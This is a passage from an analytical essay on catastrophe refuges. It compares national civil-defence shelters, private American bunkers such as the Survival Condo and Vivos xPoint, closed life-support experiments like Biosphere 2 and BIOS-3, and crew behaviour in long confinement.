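The exercise was about furnishing the tunnel, so even a perfect result would not have shown that 10,000 people could live there. Most would have stayed on their bunks except when queuing for taps and dry toilets. Herzog says they would have had to bring their own food and could not have heated it. In a 1986 Reuters report, *Swiss review nuclear protection*, Conradi mentions cans of food behind the tunnel walls. Both accounts could be right if the cans were for the staff and the hospital, which had the only kitchens. A guide to the site told NPR, in *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers*, that food, water and power would have run out after two weeks.

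### The 4.5 months of food

Beckstead writes that Swiss bunkers contain 4.5 months of food and basic fuel. The claim comes from the *Wall Street Journal* article, which says the government keeps these supplies in communal bunkers. If the claim were true, the bunkers would be much closer to refuges than they appear.

The article seems to have confused the shelters with Switzerland's national reserves. *Range of compulsory stocks*, from the Federal Office for National Economic Supply (FONES), lists a reserve of four and a half months for petrol, diesel and heating oil. Stocks of food such as rice, sugar, cooking oil and grain cover two to four months of normal demand. About 280 private companies own and manage the reserves and rotate the goods through their usual sales channels, according to FONES's *Strategic stockpiling*. SwissCommunity's *Switzerland's emergency stocks* gives grain mills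 as an example of such companies. A family sheltering in its basement would have no more access to this food than to a supermarket's stock.

People would eat whatever they brought to the shelter. Official advice is to keep about a week's food and nine litres of water per person at home. At three litres a day, nine litres lasts three days, so in a small shelter without working taps, water would run out first. Another Swissinfo report says that the authorities expected to have time to stock the shelters after a warning. How long the shelters could support people would therefore depend on how much warning there was.

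Shelters are usually designed for stays of 14 days, based on how quickly fallout loses its radioactivity. A shelter that draws in outside air can supply oxygen for as long as its blower and filter work, although Swissinfo describes the 14 days as a limit on oxygen. BABS says people could technically stay for weeks, but it currently plans for repeated stays of a few hours to a few days, which suits air raids better than a nuclear war.

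### Finland and its neighbours

Finland fought off a Soviet invasion during the Second World War and began requiring shelters under apartment blocks and offices in the 1950s. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government counted these shelters. According to Reuters' *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023), they have room for 4.8 million of the country's 5.5 million people.

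The average Finnish shelter has 95 places, about four times as many as the average Swiss one, so it has fewer blowers and filters to maintain per person. Helsinki has about 5,500 shelters with 900,000 places, more than its permanent population, according to the City of Helsinki's *Civil defence*. Some of the larger shelters serve as car parks or sports halls in peacetime. This pays for part of the space and probably helps with upkeep, since regular users notice flooding or failed ventilation.

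Finnish law allows 72 hours to make a shelter ready, so the Finns, like the planners of the Greenbrier, are counting on a crisis that builds up over days. An Interior Ministry release carried by IEU Monitoring (2025) describes a study of 245 inspection records, which found that a few shelters would miss the deadline, in one example because repairing a sewer valve would take too long. The study also found that poor maintenance was often due to negligence and that older shelters generally needed more repairs.

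Sweden has a similar network. *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, from the country's civil defence agency, MCF, says that people should be able to stay for at least three days and that the shelters provide no food. According to a Swissinfo comparison, Sweden had 7.2 million places in 2006, enough for 81 per cent of its people. It now has about seven million, but its population has grown, so coverage has fallen to about two-thirds.

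| Country | Shelters | Places | Places per shelter | Share of residents | Time to make ready | Planned stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 370,000 | over 9 million | 24 | about 100% | 5 days | hours to days; design figure 14 days |
| Finland | 50,500 | 4.8 million | 95 | 87% | 72 hours | — |
| Sweden | 64,000 | about 7 million | 109 | about 66% | — | at least 3 days |

Other countries have built less or built for a different purpose. Albania's Communist government built small concrete bunkers all over the country, but most were firing positions against an invasion and had no beds or filtered air. In the 1960s the United States mainly identified and marked existing basements and large buildings that would give some protection from fallout, and stocked many of them with water and crackers. This was quick and cheap, but the buildings gave little protection against blast, and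 the government later let the supplies go stale.

Germany has public shelter places for only 480,000 people, or 0.57 per cent of its population, according to *Switzerland is planning to spend £200 million upgrading its network*. The head of Germany's civil protection office thinks a new network would take at least a generation to build. Dodt (2025) reports in *Why Europe lags behind Switzerland in bunker safety* that Germany is considering measures similar to Switzerland's. In January 2025, Norway's government proposed requiring shelters again in large new buildings, and a Polish law that provides for shelter space in some new buildings took effect. All of these plans are meant to help people survive a war, and none is an attempt to build a refuge.

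### Millions of survivors, little food

Switzerland, Finland and Sweden have about 21 million shelter places between them. If only one place in a thousand kept its occupant alive, 21,000 people would survive. That is sixteen times the founding population of 1,300 that Bradshaw and colleagues estimated, and far more people than any proposed refuge would hold. The survivors would be ordinary families, so their ages and sexes would be far better balanced than those of legislators in a government bunker.

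The shelters mainly protect against nuclear war, which many people would survive without them. Beckstead cites a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of Russians in the first 30 days. Even if 77 per cent of Americans died, tens of millions would still be alive. So however many lives the shelters saved, they would hardly change the chance that humanity survives the first month of such a war.

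The greater threat to the species would come afterwards, if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests for several years. People who had spent two weeks in a shelter would face the same failed harvests as everyone else, and there would be more people to feed because the shelters had saved lives. The filters might matter more in an epidemic of a deadly airborne microbe, but only for as long as people could stay inside.

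For a long catastrophe, Switzerland's food warehouses may matter more than its shelters. Three months of food for nine million people would in principle feed 100,000 people for more than 20 years, but much of it would spoil long before then. The 100,000 would also have to keep the rest of the population from eating it.

Switzerland could also stock a few large shelters for a much smaller group. One person eating 2,300 calories a day, the figure Swiss planners use, needs a little over a tonne of dry staples and oil for five years. That takes up about two cubic metres, so if 200 people had Lucerne's 2,000-place shelter to themselves, their food would fit easily. They would still need a secure water supply, spare filters and power for far longer than two weeks. They would also have to live together for years in rooms meant for a stay of days, which none of the national programmes plans for.

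## Private shelters: the Survival Condo and Vivos xPoint

The national programmes plan for stays of days or weeks, but some American companies sell places in shelters that they say will keep people alive for a year, or even five. The two best-known sites are the Survival Condo, a luxury apartment block in a former missile silo in Kansas, and Vivos xPoint, a field of old munitions bunkers in South Dakota. Most of the figures come from the sellers, but reporters, a scholar and the South Dakota courts have looked into some of their claims.

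### A missile silo in Kansas

The US government built the silo in the early 1960s for an Atlas F nuclear missile. Larry Hall, a property developer, bought it in 2008 and says he spent $20 million converting it into 15 underground floors, about 200 feet deep. Seven floors hold private apartments. Hall designed the building to support up to 75 people for up to five years, and according to an article on the USC Price School website, 55 residents have bought in.

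Half a floor costs $1.5 million, a full floor $3 million and a penthouse $4.5 million, all in cash. The owner of a full floor also pays $5,000 a month. Residents share a pool, a cinema, a climbing wall and an imitation grocery shop. Hall argues that these amenities help people survive, because anyone who had to search through cardboard boxes for every meal would soon get depressed.

Bradley Garrett, who spent three years studying people who prepare for disasters, toured the silo with Hall in 2018. He wrote in The Conversation that he saw blast doors, an air filtration unit and racks of food with a 25-year shelf life. Katherine Burgess had visited a year earlier for the Miami Herald's *Enjoy freshly-baked brownies in a luxury underground condo as doomsday rages outside*. She found that the walk-in freezer and the tanks for raising fish and growing vegetables were empty, though Hall said he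 had already sold every apartment. With the tanks empty, residents would have had to live on stored food. Hall told her there was enough freeze-dried and canned food to last each of them five years.

### Could it last five years?

The claim about food is plausible. Over five years, 75 people would need about 80 tonnes of dry staples, or a little over a tonne each. That would cover one floor of the silo to a depth of just under a metre. But nobody outside the company seems to have counted the stock.

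The water tanks hold 75,000 gallons, the same as the Greenbrier's, for about a fifteenth as many people. Over five years, that is only half a gallon per person per day, so residents would depend on a filtration system that can treat 10,000 gallons a day, which is plenty as long as the electricity lasts.

Electricity is the most doubtful part of the plan, and Garrett notes that losing it would kill everyone inside. Hall told him the silo was using 50 to 60 kilowatts, of which a wind turbine supplied 16 to 18. Hall expects ice and hail to destroy the turbine within five years. The residents would then rely on two 100-kilowatt diesel generators, each of which Hall says could run the site for two and a half years.

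A generator of that size burns roughly four gallons an hour at half load. Running it continuously for five years would take about 180,000 gallons, more than four times what the Greenbrier stored. Garrett doesn't give the capacity of the fuel tanks. The generators would also need spare parts, and fresh oil every few hundred hours. The silo would presumably use more power with 75 people living there than it did during his visit.

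The silo has no closed life support, although Hall calls it "a completely closed system". Its air comes through three filters that cost $30,000 each, and these would need replacing during a long stay with contaminated air outside.

There seems to have been no trial with a full group of residents. An ABC reporter spent a night there in 2014, according to Good Morning America, and some owners use their apartments for holidays.

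### Munitions bunkers for rent

Vivos xPoint occupies a former army depot eight miles south of Edgemont, South Dakota. The army built its 575 earth-covered concrete bunkers in 1942 to store bombs. Each has about 2,200 square feet of floor space and stands 400 feet from the next. Robert Vicino, a California businessman, began developing the site in 2016. Vivos says it could house 5,000 people, or about nine per bunker.

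The company leases the bunkers for 99 years as empty shells. They come without plumbing, electricity or air filtration, according to The Independent's *These doomsday shelters for the 1%*. A bunker doesn't protect against contaminated air until the tenant installs a filter. Vivos once estimated that the essentials, including a generator, wiring, vents and a septic system, would cost about $12,000, and that interior walls, flooring and energy storage would add $20,300.

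A bunker at Vivos xPoint now costs $55,000 to lease or $75,000 to buy outright, according to *Igloo bunkers owner sued in federal RICO civil fraud lawsuit* (Pfankuch, 2026). In an earlier investigation, Pfankuch described a lawsuit by a tenant who says she paid about $94,000 for building work that was still unfinished four years later. A couple from North Dakota paid about $140,000 for a lease and construction and were still waiting after three years. Vicino blamed a shortage of workers and said the contracts allowed for delays.

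When Pfankuch visited in October 2024, the gate was open and there were no guards. Vivos had not built most of the shared facilities it advertised, such as a clinic and a restaurant. Vicino replied that the contracts don't guarantee these facilities, and that he had recently hired a security company.

By May 2026, tenants had leased about a third of the bunkers and were living full-time in a few dozen, according to Vicino's son Dante, who runs the site (*A Luxury Survivalist Community Is Tearing Itself Apart*, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026).

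### Tenants and landlord in court

By the end of 2024, residents, neighbours, Vivos and its contractors had been involved in at least 16 lawsuits or other legal actions. In the most violent dispute, in August 2024, a tenant named David Streeter shot a Vivos contractor in the chest during a confrontation outside Streeter's bunker. Streeter gave him first aid and drove him to meet an ambulance, and the man survived. A grand jury declined to indict Streeter, and a judge later ruled that he had immunity because he acted in self-defence.

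Another case concerned the lease itself. Daniel Sindorf paid $35,000 for a bunker in 2020, and Vivos later tried to evict him for brandishing a gun, under a rule it had added after he signed. Sindorf said he drew the gun to protect himself from dogs. A lower court held that the lease was void because Vivos could rewrite the rules whenever it liked. The state's Supreme Court reversed this in April 2026, ruling in *Vivos xPoint Investment Group, LLC v. Daniel Sindorf* (Salter, 2026) that Vivos may change the rules if it acts reasonably and in good faith. The court did not decide whether Sindorf had broken the rule, and his lawyer told Pfankuch that he would fight the eviction on other grounds.

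Two larger claims threaten the company's finances. A proposed class action from September 2025 seeks to recover everything that up to 150 tenants have spent, which their lawyer estimates at more than $17 million. In September 2026, an investor sued under federal racketeering law, alleging fraud. The investor had put $1 million into the company and paid $110,000 for a finished bunker. Vicino did not respond to Pfankuch's request for comment on that suit. He has previously blamed "bad apples" for the complaints and says he follows the lease.

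Reporters probably hear more from angry tenants than from satisfied ones. Philippe Briggs, a retired police detective who keeps a year's supply of food in his bunker, told the *Journal* he had had no trouble with the management. Still, people there have quarreled over dogs and septic tanks while they can leave, call the sheriff or go to court, none of which would be possible in a sealed shelter.

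### Steel shelters and private estates

A family can also buy a steel shelter and bury it at home. Atlas Survival Shelters' *Pricing & Sizes* (2025) lists models from $60,000, for an 8-by-12-foot shelter, to $475,000. The simplest have a ladder and a 110-gallon water tank, while the most expensive have bedrooms, a full kitchen and a 600-gallon tank. All have an air filter. The list doesn't give the number of people a shelter can hold or for how long, but at a gallon per person per day, the smallest tank would last four people 27 days.

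Some families build on a larger scale. Fortune (2024) describes a bunker under the grounds of a Californian house, with two kitchens and beds for about 25. The owner had since sold the house, so the family no longer had the bunker. Mark Zuckerberg's estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai includes a 5,000-square-foot underground shelter with its own energy and food supplies, according to planning documents obtained by *Wired* and summarised in *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026). The shelter is smaller than three floors of the Survival Condo.

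### The price of a year's protection

Vivos also sells places in an underground shelter in Indiana, which it says can support people for up to a year. In a 2014 lawsuit, an Illinois family of four alleged fraud and said they had paid $140,000 for places, first in a Kansas bunker and then in Indiana. The case ended in a settlement.

The table compares what buyers pay because the builders' costs are mostly unknown. For xPoint, it combines the current lease, a $3,000 water connection and the $94,000 that one tenant says she paid for construction.

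| Product | Price | People | Price per place | Endurance | Price per place per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival Condo, full floor | $3 million | about 11 | $280,000 | 5 years claimed | $56,000 |
| Vivos Indiana | $140,000 | 4 | $35,000 | up to 1 year claimed | $35,000 |
| Vivos xPoint, fitted out | $152,000 | about 9 | $17,500 | 1 year, if tenants stock it | $17,500 |
| Atlas, smallest model | $60,000 | 4 (assumed) | $15,000 | 27 days of water | about $200,000 |

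The xPoint price looks low partly because it excludes food and partly because it assumes nine people in each bunker. With four people, the price per place rises to $38,000. The steel shelter looks expensive because it comes with so little water, and a few extra barrels would improve the figure a lot. The Survival Condo's price includes five years of food but not the monthly fees, which add $56,000 per place over a ten-year wait for a disaster.

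### Demand in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, Curran and Cameron reported in *Outages spark demand for homes with bunkers* that interest in off-grid property had surged after cyberattacks, technical outages and a nationwide halt to flights. Asking prices included $289,000 for a one-bedroom nuclear shelter in Colorado and $1.245 million for a former missile base in Washington state. Vice President JD Vance said friends had asked him whether they should prepare to build a bunker, and that his answer was no.

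The evidence for this surge comes from estate agents and a bunker builder, who cite enquiries but no sales figures. At xPoint, demand seems to have been flat. Vicino said in late 2024 that he had leased more than 200 bunkers, and his son said in May 2026 that "about a third" were leased, which would be roughly 190. The price of a lease rose from $25,000 in the early years to $55,000 by July 2023 and was still $55,000 in September 2026. The lawsuits may have put some buyers off.

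### Getting there

Capital & Main points out that the Survival Condo's owners are relying on a disaster that leaves them time to get to Kansas. *How the 1% Will Survive an Apocalypse* (Weiss, 2019) describes a reporter's trip from New York in 2019, which took two flights and a drive of nearly 200 miles. Hall replies that some owners have private planes, that many have armoured vehicles with large fuel tanks, and that the site can collect people from up to 400 miles away. At 50 miles an hour, the longest round trip would take 16 hours, and New York is about three times as far away as the 400-mile limit.

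Like the Greenbrier's evacuation plan, these arrangements depend on early warning. They would also fail if roads and airports closed. Briggs, who lives in Las Vegas, says he could use his South Dakota bunker in an emergency "if I can get there".

### Guards after money loses its value

Armed guards patrol the Survival Condo in normal times. After a collapse, their wages might buy nothing, and they would have their own families to protect. They would also know the site and have weapons, so they could try to take it over.

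Hall's plan assumes that the outdoor guards will go home. The residents would then defend themselves with a remote-controlled gun on the roof and weapons from three armouries. Every adult would work four hours a day and change jobs each month, with at least two people always on security duty. Relying on residents removes some of the risk of a takeover by guards, but it makes the defence depend on business people, lawyers and doctors. Some employees also live in the silo, though Hall won't say how many. The residents would need these employees to keep the machinery running, but the employees, like the guards, would have little use for wages.

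The owners could offer the guards and their families places in the silo. But ten guards with families of four would take 40 of the 75 places, and those 40 are worth about $11 million at current prices.

Authority inside the silo also depends on wealth from before the disaster. The owner of a full floor has twice the vote of an owner of half a floor. Residents would stop paying fees during a lockdown and owe Hall the money afterwards. When asked what would happen if there were no society left to pay him back, Hall said that residents would at least be alive and well.

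### Who owns the bunker afterwards

A buyer also depends on the seller staying in business until the disaster comes. From 2007, Barrett Moore sold places in a compound in northern Michigan for hundreds of thousands of dollars, payable in instalments. The Intercept's *The Future Dystopic Hellscape Is Upon Us* (2021) recounts his rise and fall. Survival Condo owners have some protection because a non-profit company, with owners on its board, holds the silo. At xPoint most occupants are tenants. Their lawyer told Pfankuch that they could take over the bunkers and the land if the class action succeeds and Vivos can't pay.

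After a collapse, there might be no court to enforce a lease or a title deed, so whoever was already inside would have a strong advantage. Most xPoint leaseholders live elsewhere and might arrive to find that a neighbour had occupied their bunker and eaten their food.

### The buyers as founders

Neither company chooses its customers to help humanity recover. Discover's *Finally, a Home Where You Can Enjoy the Post-Apocalypse* reports that Hall screens buyers for violent crimes, health problems and anger. Buyers also need at least $1.5 million in cash. In 2017 the owners included one doctor and one dentist. Vicino says he rejects 20 to 25 per cent of applicants after background checks. Lovemoney's *Doomsday refuge* says Vivos also asks about skills, but several of the tenants in Pfankuch's reports had retired or planned to retire there.

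Even when full, the Survival Condo would hold fewer than the roughly 100 founders needed under the lower estimates. In 2017, its owners had 19 children aged 3 to 21. Many would now be young adults, which would help with repopulation if they reached the silo in time.

Vivos xPoint has more room than the Survival Condo, and a few dozen households already live there. They wouldn't need any warning, so in this respect xPoint is closer to the permanently staffed refuge Hanson had in mind. If every leased bunker held four people, the site would have about 760. These people would still need to produce food on a dry prairie once their stores ran out.

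## Biosphere 2 and the problem of sealed life support

The bunkers and shelters described so far draw in outside air and rely on stored supplies. A refuge that had to stay sealed for decades would need closed life support, which means recycling its air, water and food. The most ambitious attempt at this has been Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in the Arizona desert where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993.

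### What one person needs each day

The table's design figures for a NASA space station come from the National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support*, and its estimate of body heat comes from Lunarpedia's *Needs and Effluents*.

| Taken in | Amount per day | Given off | Amount per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.83 kg | Carbon dioxide | 1.00 kg |
| Dry food | 0.62 kg | Water in breath and sweat | 2.28 kg |
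| Water in food and drink | 3.55 kg | Urine | 1.50 kg |
| | | Heat | 137 watts on average |

Washing, laundry and flushing bring the total intake to 31 kilograms. A hundred people would also warm a sealed space as much as a 14-kilowatt heater, not counting any machinery.

In a closed room, rising carbon dioxide becomes a problem before falling oxygen does. A kilogram of carbon dioxide fills about half a cubic metre. If the Greenbrier bunker's ceilings were three metres high, each of its 1,100 occupants would have had about 29 cubic metres of air. After about five hours, carbon dioxide would have passed the limit of roughly 0.4 per cent that NASA (2023) sets for its crews. After the 72 hours that the bunker's air was supposed to last, it would have reached nearly 6 per cent, enough to make people seriously ill. Oxygen would have fallen to about 14 per cent, which is unpleasant but survivable.

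Canisters of lithium hydroxide can absorb the carbon dioxide, but they are heavy. A logistics presentation by NASA (2023) allows 1.75 kilograms of them per person per day, more than the person's oxygen and dry food combined. For 100 people over ten years, that comes to about 640 tonnes of canisters, plus 300 tonnes of oxygen, 230 tonnes of dry food and 1,300 tonnes of water for eating and drinking.

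Machines can clean water, remove carbon dioxide with reusable filters and split water to make oxygen. They don't replace the food, which is why most attempts at closed life support include plants. In simplified form, the chemistry is

CO₂ + H₂O ⇌ CH₂O + O₂

Photosynthesis turns carbon dioxide and water into sugars and oxygen. People and microbes reverse this reaction when they use food for energy. In principle, plants that provide all of a crew's food also supply all the oxygen the crew needs, as long as nothing else in the building uses it up.

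### A farm under glass

Space Biospheres Ventures, a private company, built Biosphere 2 as a miniature Earth. The airtight building covered 1.28 hectares and contained a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh, a small ocean and about 3,000 species. Two large chambers with flexible membranes let the air expand in the heat of the day without bursting the glass. The building cost $150 million, according to *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997). That is about $19 million per crew place, some 300 times the cost per place at the Greenbrier after adjusting for inflation, although much of the building was for ecological research rather than supporting the crew.

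The farm had 2,000 square metres of growing space, or 250 per person. Silverstone and Nelson (1996), who were both members of the crew, report in *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* that it produced about 80 per cent of the crew's food over the two years, although the aim had been to grow all of it. Three months' worth of food, grown inside before the doors closed, could account for most of the shortfall.

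Sweet potatoes and bananas provided nearly 40 per cent of the calories grown during the mission. The crew also grew rice, wheat, peanuts, beets and papayas, and kept goats and chickens. Farming, processing and cooking took up 45 per cent of their working time.

The main constraint on growing food was light. The glass and its steel frame blocked 50 to 60 per cent of the sunlight, and both winters were unusually cloudy. The best of three wheat crops received about three times as much light as the worst and yielded six times as much grain. Mites also ruined many of the potatoes and beans. A refuge that relied on sunlight to grow crops would do even worse after a disaster that darkened the sky.

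### Hunger and health

The crew ate about 2,200 calories a day on average, while NASA plans for about 3,000. In the first six months they each lost between 9 and 22 per cent of their body weight. They regained some of it in the second year, but left about 9 kilograms lighter on average than they entered.

Nelson, Burgess and colleagues (1993), in *Using a Closed Ecological System to Study Earth's Biosphere*, report that the crew's average cholesterol fell from about 195 to 125, and that their blood pressure and white blood cell counts dropped. They compare these changes to those in laboratory mice that live longer on restricted diets. But these researchers all worked on the project, and a two-year study of eight people cannot show whether such a diet lengthens human life. The diet provided almost no vitamin D and too little vitamin B12, so the crew had access to supplements.

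Flying insects declined sharply and the hummingbirds died out, leaving fewer pollinators. This did limited harm to the food supply because rice, sweet potatoes and bananas can produce a crop without insects. The loss would matter more over several decades because many other plants need pollinators to produce seed. Cockroaches also became a growing nuisance.

### Where the oxygen went

When Biosphere 2 was sealed on 26 September 1991, its air contained 20.9 per cent oxygen. By mid-January 1993, oxygen had fallen to about 14.4 per cent (Dempster, 2008, *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*). Allowing for the site's altitude, this was like living at about 4,000 metres.

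The oxygen loss started in the soil. The builders had brought in about 30,000 tonnes of it, and compost and peat made up a quarter of the farm's soil. Microbes fed on this organic matter, using oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. The plants couldn't turn the carbon dioxide back into oxygen fast enough because many were still small and the light was poor.

Earth's atmosphere is so large that an imbalance like this takes a long time to show. The soil in Biosphere 2 held more than 5,000 times as much carbon as the air did, whereas Earth's soil holds about twice as much as its air. The missing oxygen weighed roughly 12 tonnes, nearly four times what eight people would consume in 16 months. Yet the microbes could have used that much by breaking down at most a few per cent of the soil's carbon.

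Microbes release about one molecule of carbon dioxide for every molecule of oxygen they consume, so the carbon dioxide level should have risen by about six percentage points. But it averaged only 0.25 per cent in December 1991 and 0.11 per cent the following June. This made it harder to identify soil microbes as the cause of the oxygen loss. One rival theory was that iron or other minerals in the soil were taking up the oxygen.

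The explanation turned out to be the building's concrete. Concrete contains calcium hydroxide, which reacts with carbon dioxide to form calcium carbonate:

Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

The carbon dioxide, and the oxygen in it, ended up locked inside the walls, where plants could no longer recover it. A team led by the geochemist Jeff Severinghaus published this explanation in 1994.

The crew's equipment added to the oxygen loss. In the first winter they ran a scrubber that turned carbon dioxide into calcium carbonate, but the furnace meant to release the gas later broke down. The scrubber accounted for nearly one percentage point of the missing oxygen, or about a seventh of the total.

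The concrete hid the problem, but it probably also protected the crew. Without it, carbon dioxide could have risen high enough to force them out before the lack of oxygen did.

In January 1993 the project's doctors advised action, and the operators pumped in pure oxygen over several weeks until the level reached 19 per cent. They had already let in outside air in December 1991 to replace the one-tenth of the atmosphere lost during leak tests. Oxygen had been falling by about a quarter of a percentage point a month before the injection, and at that rate it would have dropped to around 12 per cent by the end of the mission. A sealed refuge would have needed its own oxygen reserve to prevent this.

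Dempster calculates that a leak of 1 per cent of the air per day would have hidden the whole decline. So a short trial in a leaky habitat provides little evidence about whether the same design would work when tightly sealed for years.

### The split in the crew and the second mission

Before the first mission was half over, the crew had split into two groups of four. They disagreed about how the science should be run and whether to support the project's management. Jane Poynter, a crew member, later described former close friends as enemies who barely spoke to each other. The crew still did the farm work together and stayed for the full two years. Hunger and low oxygen probably made the quarrel worse, but it was also tied to a power struggle outside the enclosure.

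A second crew of seven entered Biosphere 2 in March 1994, after the operators had added lamps to the farm. Within weeks Ed Bass, who financed the project, removed its managers in a dispute over how they were running it. Two members of the first crew then opened the doors from outside, saying they feared for the safety of the people within. The mission ended that September. Life support had not failed, but the trial was too short to show whether the improvements would have lasted. The building later lost its airtight seal.

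### BIOS-3 and its imported meat

Soviet scientists had already tried a much smaller design. BIOS-3, completed in 1972 in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, was a 315-cubic-metre underground steel box whose materials cost about $1 million. Crews of two or three spent up to six months inside, growing wheat, vegetables and an oil-rich sedge called chufa under powerful lamps.

The system recycled all of its oxygen and nearly all of its water. Estimates of the share of food grown inside range from about half, according to Nelson and colleagues, to more than three-quarters by dry weight in the experimenters' accounts. The main import was dried meat, which arrived through an airlock once a month. Salisbury and colleagues, two of whom worked on the project, attribute this to a belief that Siberians must have meat.

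Without recycling, each crew member would have needed 13.1 kilograms of supplies a day. Recycling cut this to 0.6 kilograms, a saving of more than 95 per cent. But water and oxygen made up most of the original weight. A habitat that recycled only those two and grew no food would still save about 93 per cent, so a habitat may need a large supply of food even with a high degree of closure.

More than half of the remaining 0.6 kilograms was fertiliser for the plants. The crew burned inedible stalks without returning the ash to the crops, and dried and stored their faeces. Only about 20 per cent of the minerals stayed in circulation. At the same rate, 100 people would use about 380 tonnes of fertiliser over 30 years.

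In the second trial, which lasted four months, nickel, lead and other metals from the equipment built up in the plants and water to as much as 20 times their starting levels. They stayed below harmful amounts, and using different materials solved the problem in the third trial. But slow contamination of this sort could ruin a refuge after ten years without showing up in a six-month test.

BIOS-3 also drew about 400 kilowatts from a hydroelectric dam 30 kilometres away and used river water for cooling. Its lamps let it run regardless of the weather, but they needed electricity.

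### Lunar Palace 1 and newer trials

China's Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, has two plant rooms, a living area and a room for raising insects, with a total volume of 500 cubic metres. In its first trial, which lasted 105 days in 2014, the plants could not absorb all the carbon dioxide from three men. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that they could once the crew was changed to one man and two women. The system had so little spare capacity that a change of crew could upset its balance.

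The longer trial ran for 370 days in 2017 and 2018. Fu, Yi and colleagues describe it in *Establishment of a closed artificial ecosystem to ensure human long-term survival* as a test of long-term operation with crew changes. Two groups of four took turns, so nobody stayed for more than 200 days at a time. The team put the degree of closure at about 98 per cent. The remaining supplies and the electricity came from outside.

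Another Chinese trial kept four people inside for 180 days. *Simulated manned Mars exploration* reports that the plants did not provide enough food, so the crew also ate packaged meals. Their daily intake still fell from about 2,600 calories in the first month to 2,000 in the fifth.

In the newest trial, in October 2025, Matthias Beach spent two weeks alone in SAM, a small sealed habitat beside the old Biosphere 2 building. During the first week, 144 dwarf pea plants absorbed part of his carbon dioxide, according to SAM (2025). He then harvested them and let the gas build up for five days as a comparison. The team planned a 30-day stay for one or two people in November 2026. Other crews have spent longer in isolation, including the four people on NASA's 378-day simulated Mars mission, but such studies mainly test how people cope, not whether a habitat can feed them.

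### A hundred people for thirty years

| Trial | Crew at one time | Longest stay | Person-years | Growing area per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosphere 2, first mission | 8 | 2 years | 16 | 250 m² |
| BIOS-3, three trials | 2–3 | 6 months | about 3 | 21–32 m² |
| Lunar Palace 1, 2017–18 | 4 | 200 days | 4 | about 30 m² |
| SAM, 2025 | 1 | 2 weeks | 0.04 | — |
| Refuge for 100 people | 100 | 30 years | 3,000 | 56 m² or more |

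The BIOS-3 team estimated the area needed to grow a complete diet, including animal products, under lamps. For a refuge of 100 people, it comes to little more than half a hectare, so space is a smaller obstacle than time. No crew has stayed sealed in for more than two years with a farm as its main source of food, and the one that managed two years needed extra oxygen. The crews in these experiments all had engineers outside, a power supply that others maintained, and the option of walking out.

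A larger crew would have a larger farm, which could lose one crop without everyone going hungry, but its pumps wouldn't last any longer. Salisbury and colleagues argue that machines are the weakest part of such a system because they can't repair themselves, while plants and microbes can reproduce. Dempster thinks a system should be tested for as long as it is meant to be used, which for a refuge could mean decades.

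For a disaster lasting up to ten years, storing the 230 tonnes of food and recycling only the air and water would probably be safer. If filters could make the outside air safe, the refuge would need to recycle only its water. A sealed farm makes sense mainly when the danger lasts longer than the food's shelf life, and nobody has yet run one for even a tenth of that shelf life.

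## How people behave in long confinement

Besides the split in the Biosphere 2 crew, evidence of how people behave when they are shut in together comes from simulated space missions, Antarctic stations and Cold War trials of fallout shelters. In nearly all of these, people knew when they would get out.

### Six men for 520 days

The best-documented case is Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars at the Institute for Biomedical Problems in Moscow. After trial runs of 14 and 105 days with other crews, six men entered a set of connected modules on 3 June 2010 and came out on 4 November 2011. Three were Russian, two came from the European Space Agency and one from China. They were aged 27 to 38 and had trained together. They had limited food and water and dealt with simulated emergencies. For most of the mission, their communication with mission control was delayed.

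In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) had each man in the crew wear a wrist device that recorded his movements and the light around him every minute. The men also answered weekly questionnaires about depression, mood and conflicts, and took regular three-minute reaction tests.

Basner, Dinges and colleagues report in *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis and alterations of sleep* that the crew became steadily less active. In the last quarter of the mission, each man was up and active for 1.1 hours a day less than in the first, and spent about half of that time asleep and half resting. But reaction times improved in the second half of the mission, probably because of the extra sleep. Activity rose sharply in the final 20 days, although the workload did not.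 Mission managers attributed this to the men looking forward to getting out, but people in a refuge might have no set date for leaving.

Sleep problems varied from man to man. One man drifted into a 25-hour day, so his bedtime moved around the clock. Another slept partly at night and partly in long daytime naps. For a fifth of the mission, one or the other of these two was asleep while the rest of the crew was awake, or awake while the rest slept. A third man developed insomnia, averaged about six and a half hours of sleep, and made nearly two-thirds of the crew's lapses in the reaction test.

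A fourth man reported some symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks, though his scores reached mild or moderate depression in only eight weeks out of 74. He and the man with insomnia accounted for 85 per cent of the reported conflicts. Only two of the six showed neither disturbed behaviour nor signs of distress during the mission.

The others may have had more trouble than they admitted. Before the mission, the men took a test of how much they tended to present themselves favorably. The man who reported depression scored 25 out of 100, and the others scored between 56 and 81. Three of them answered zero to every question about depression, every week, for 17 months. The researchers had also removed the question about suicidal thoughts out of cultural sensitivity.

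The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control but only eight with each other, possibly because mission control gave the men a shared target for their frustration. A refuge would have no mission control, so its occupants might quarrel more with each other.

An earlier simulation at the same institute, SFINCSS-99, went less smoothly. Its three groups of four had not met or trained together beforehand. One volunteer left on day 63, and Basner and colleagues think the reason was probably a conflict at a New Year's party.

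### Antarctic winters

Antarctic stations resemble a refuge because they can be cut off from outside help. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* notes that for parts of the winter nobody can bring in supplies, and that evacuation may be impossible even in an emergency.

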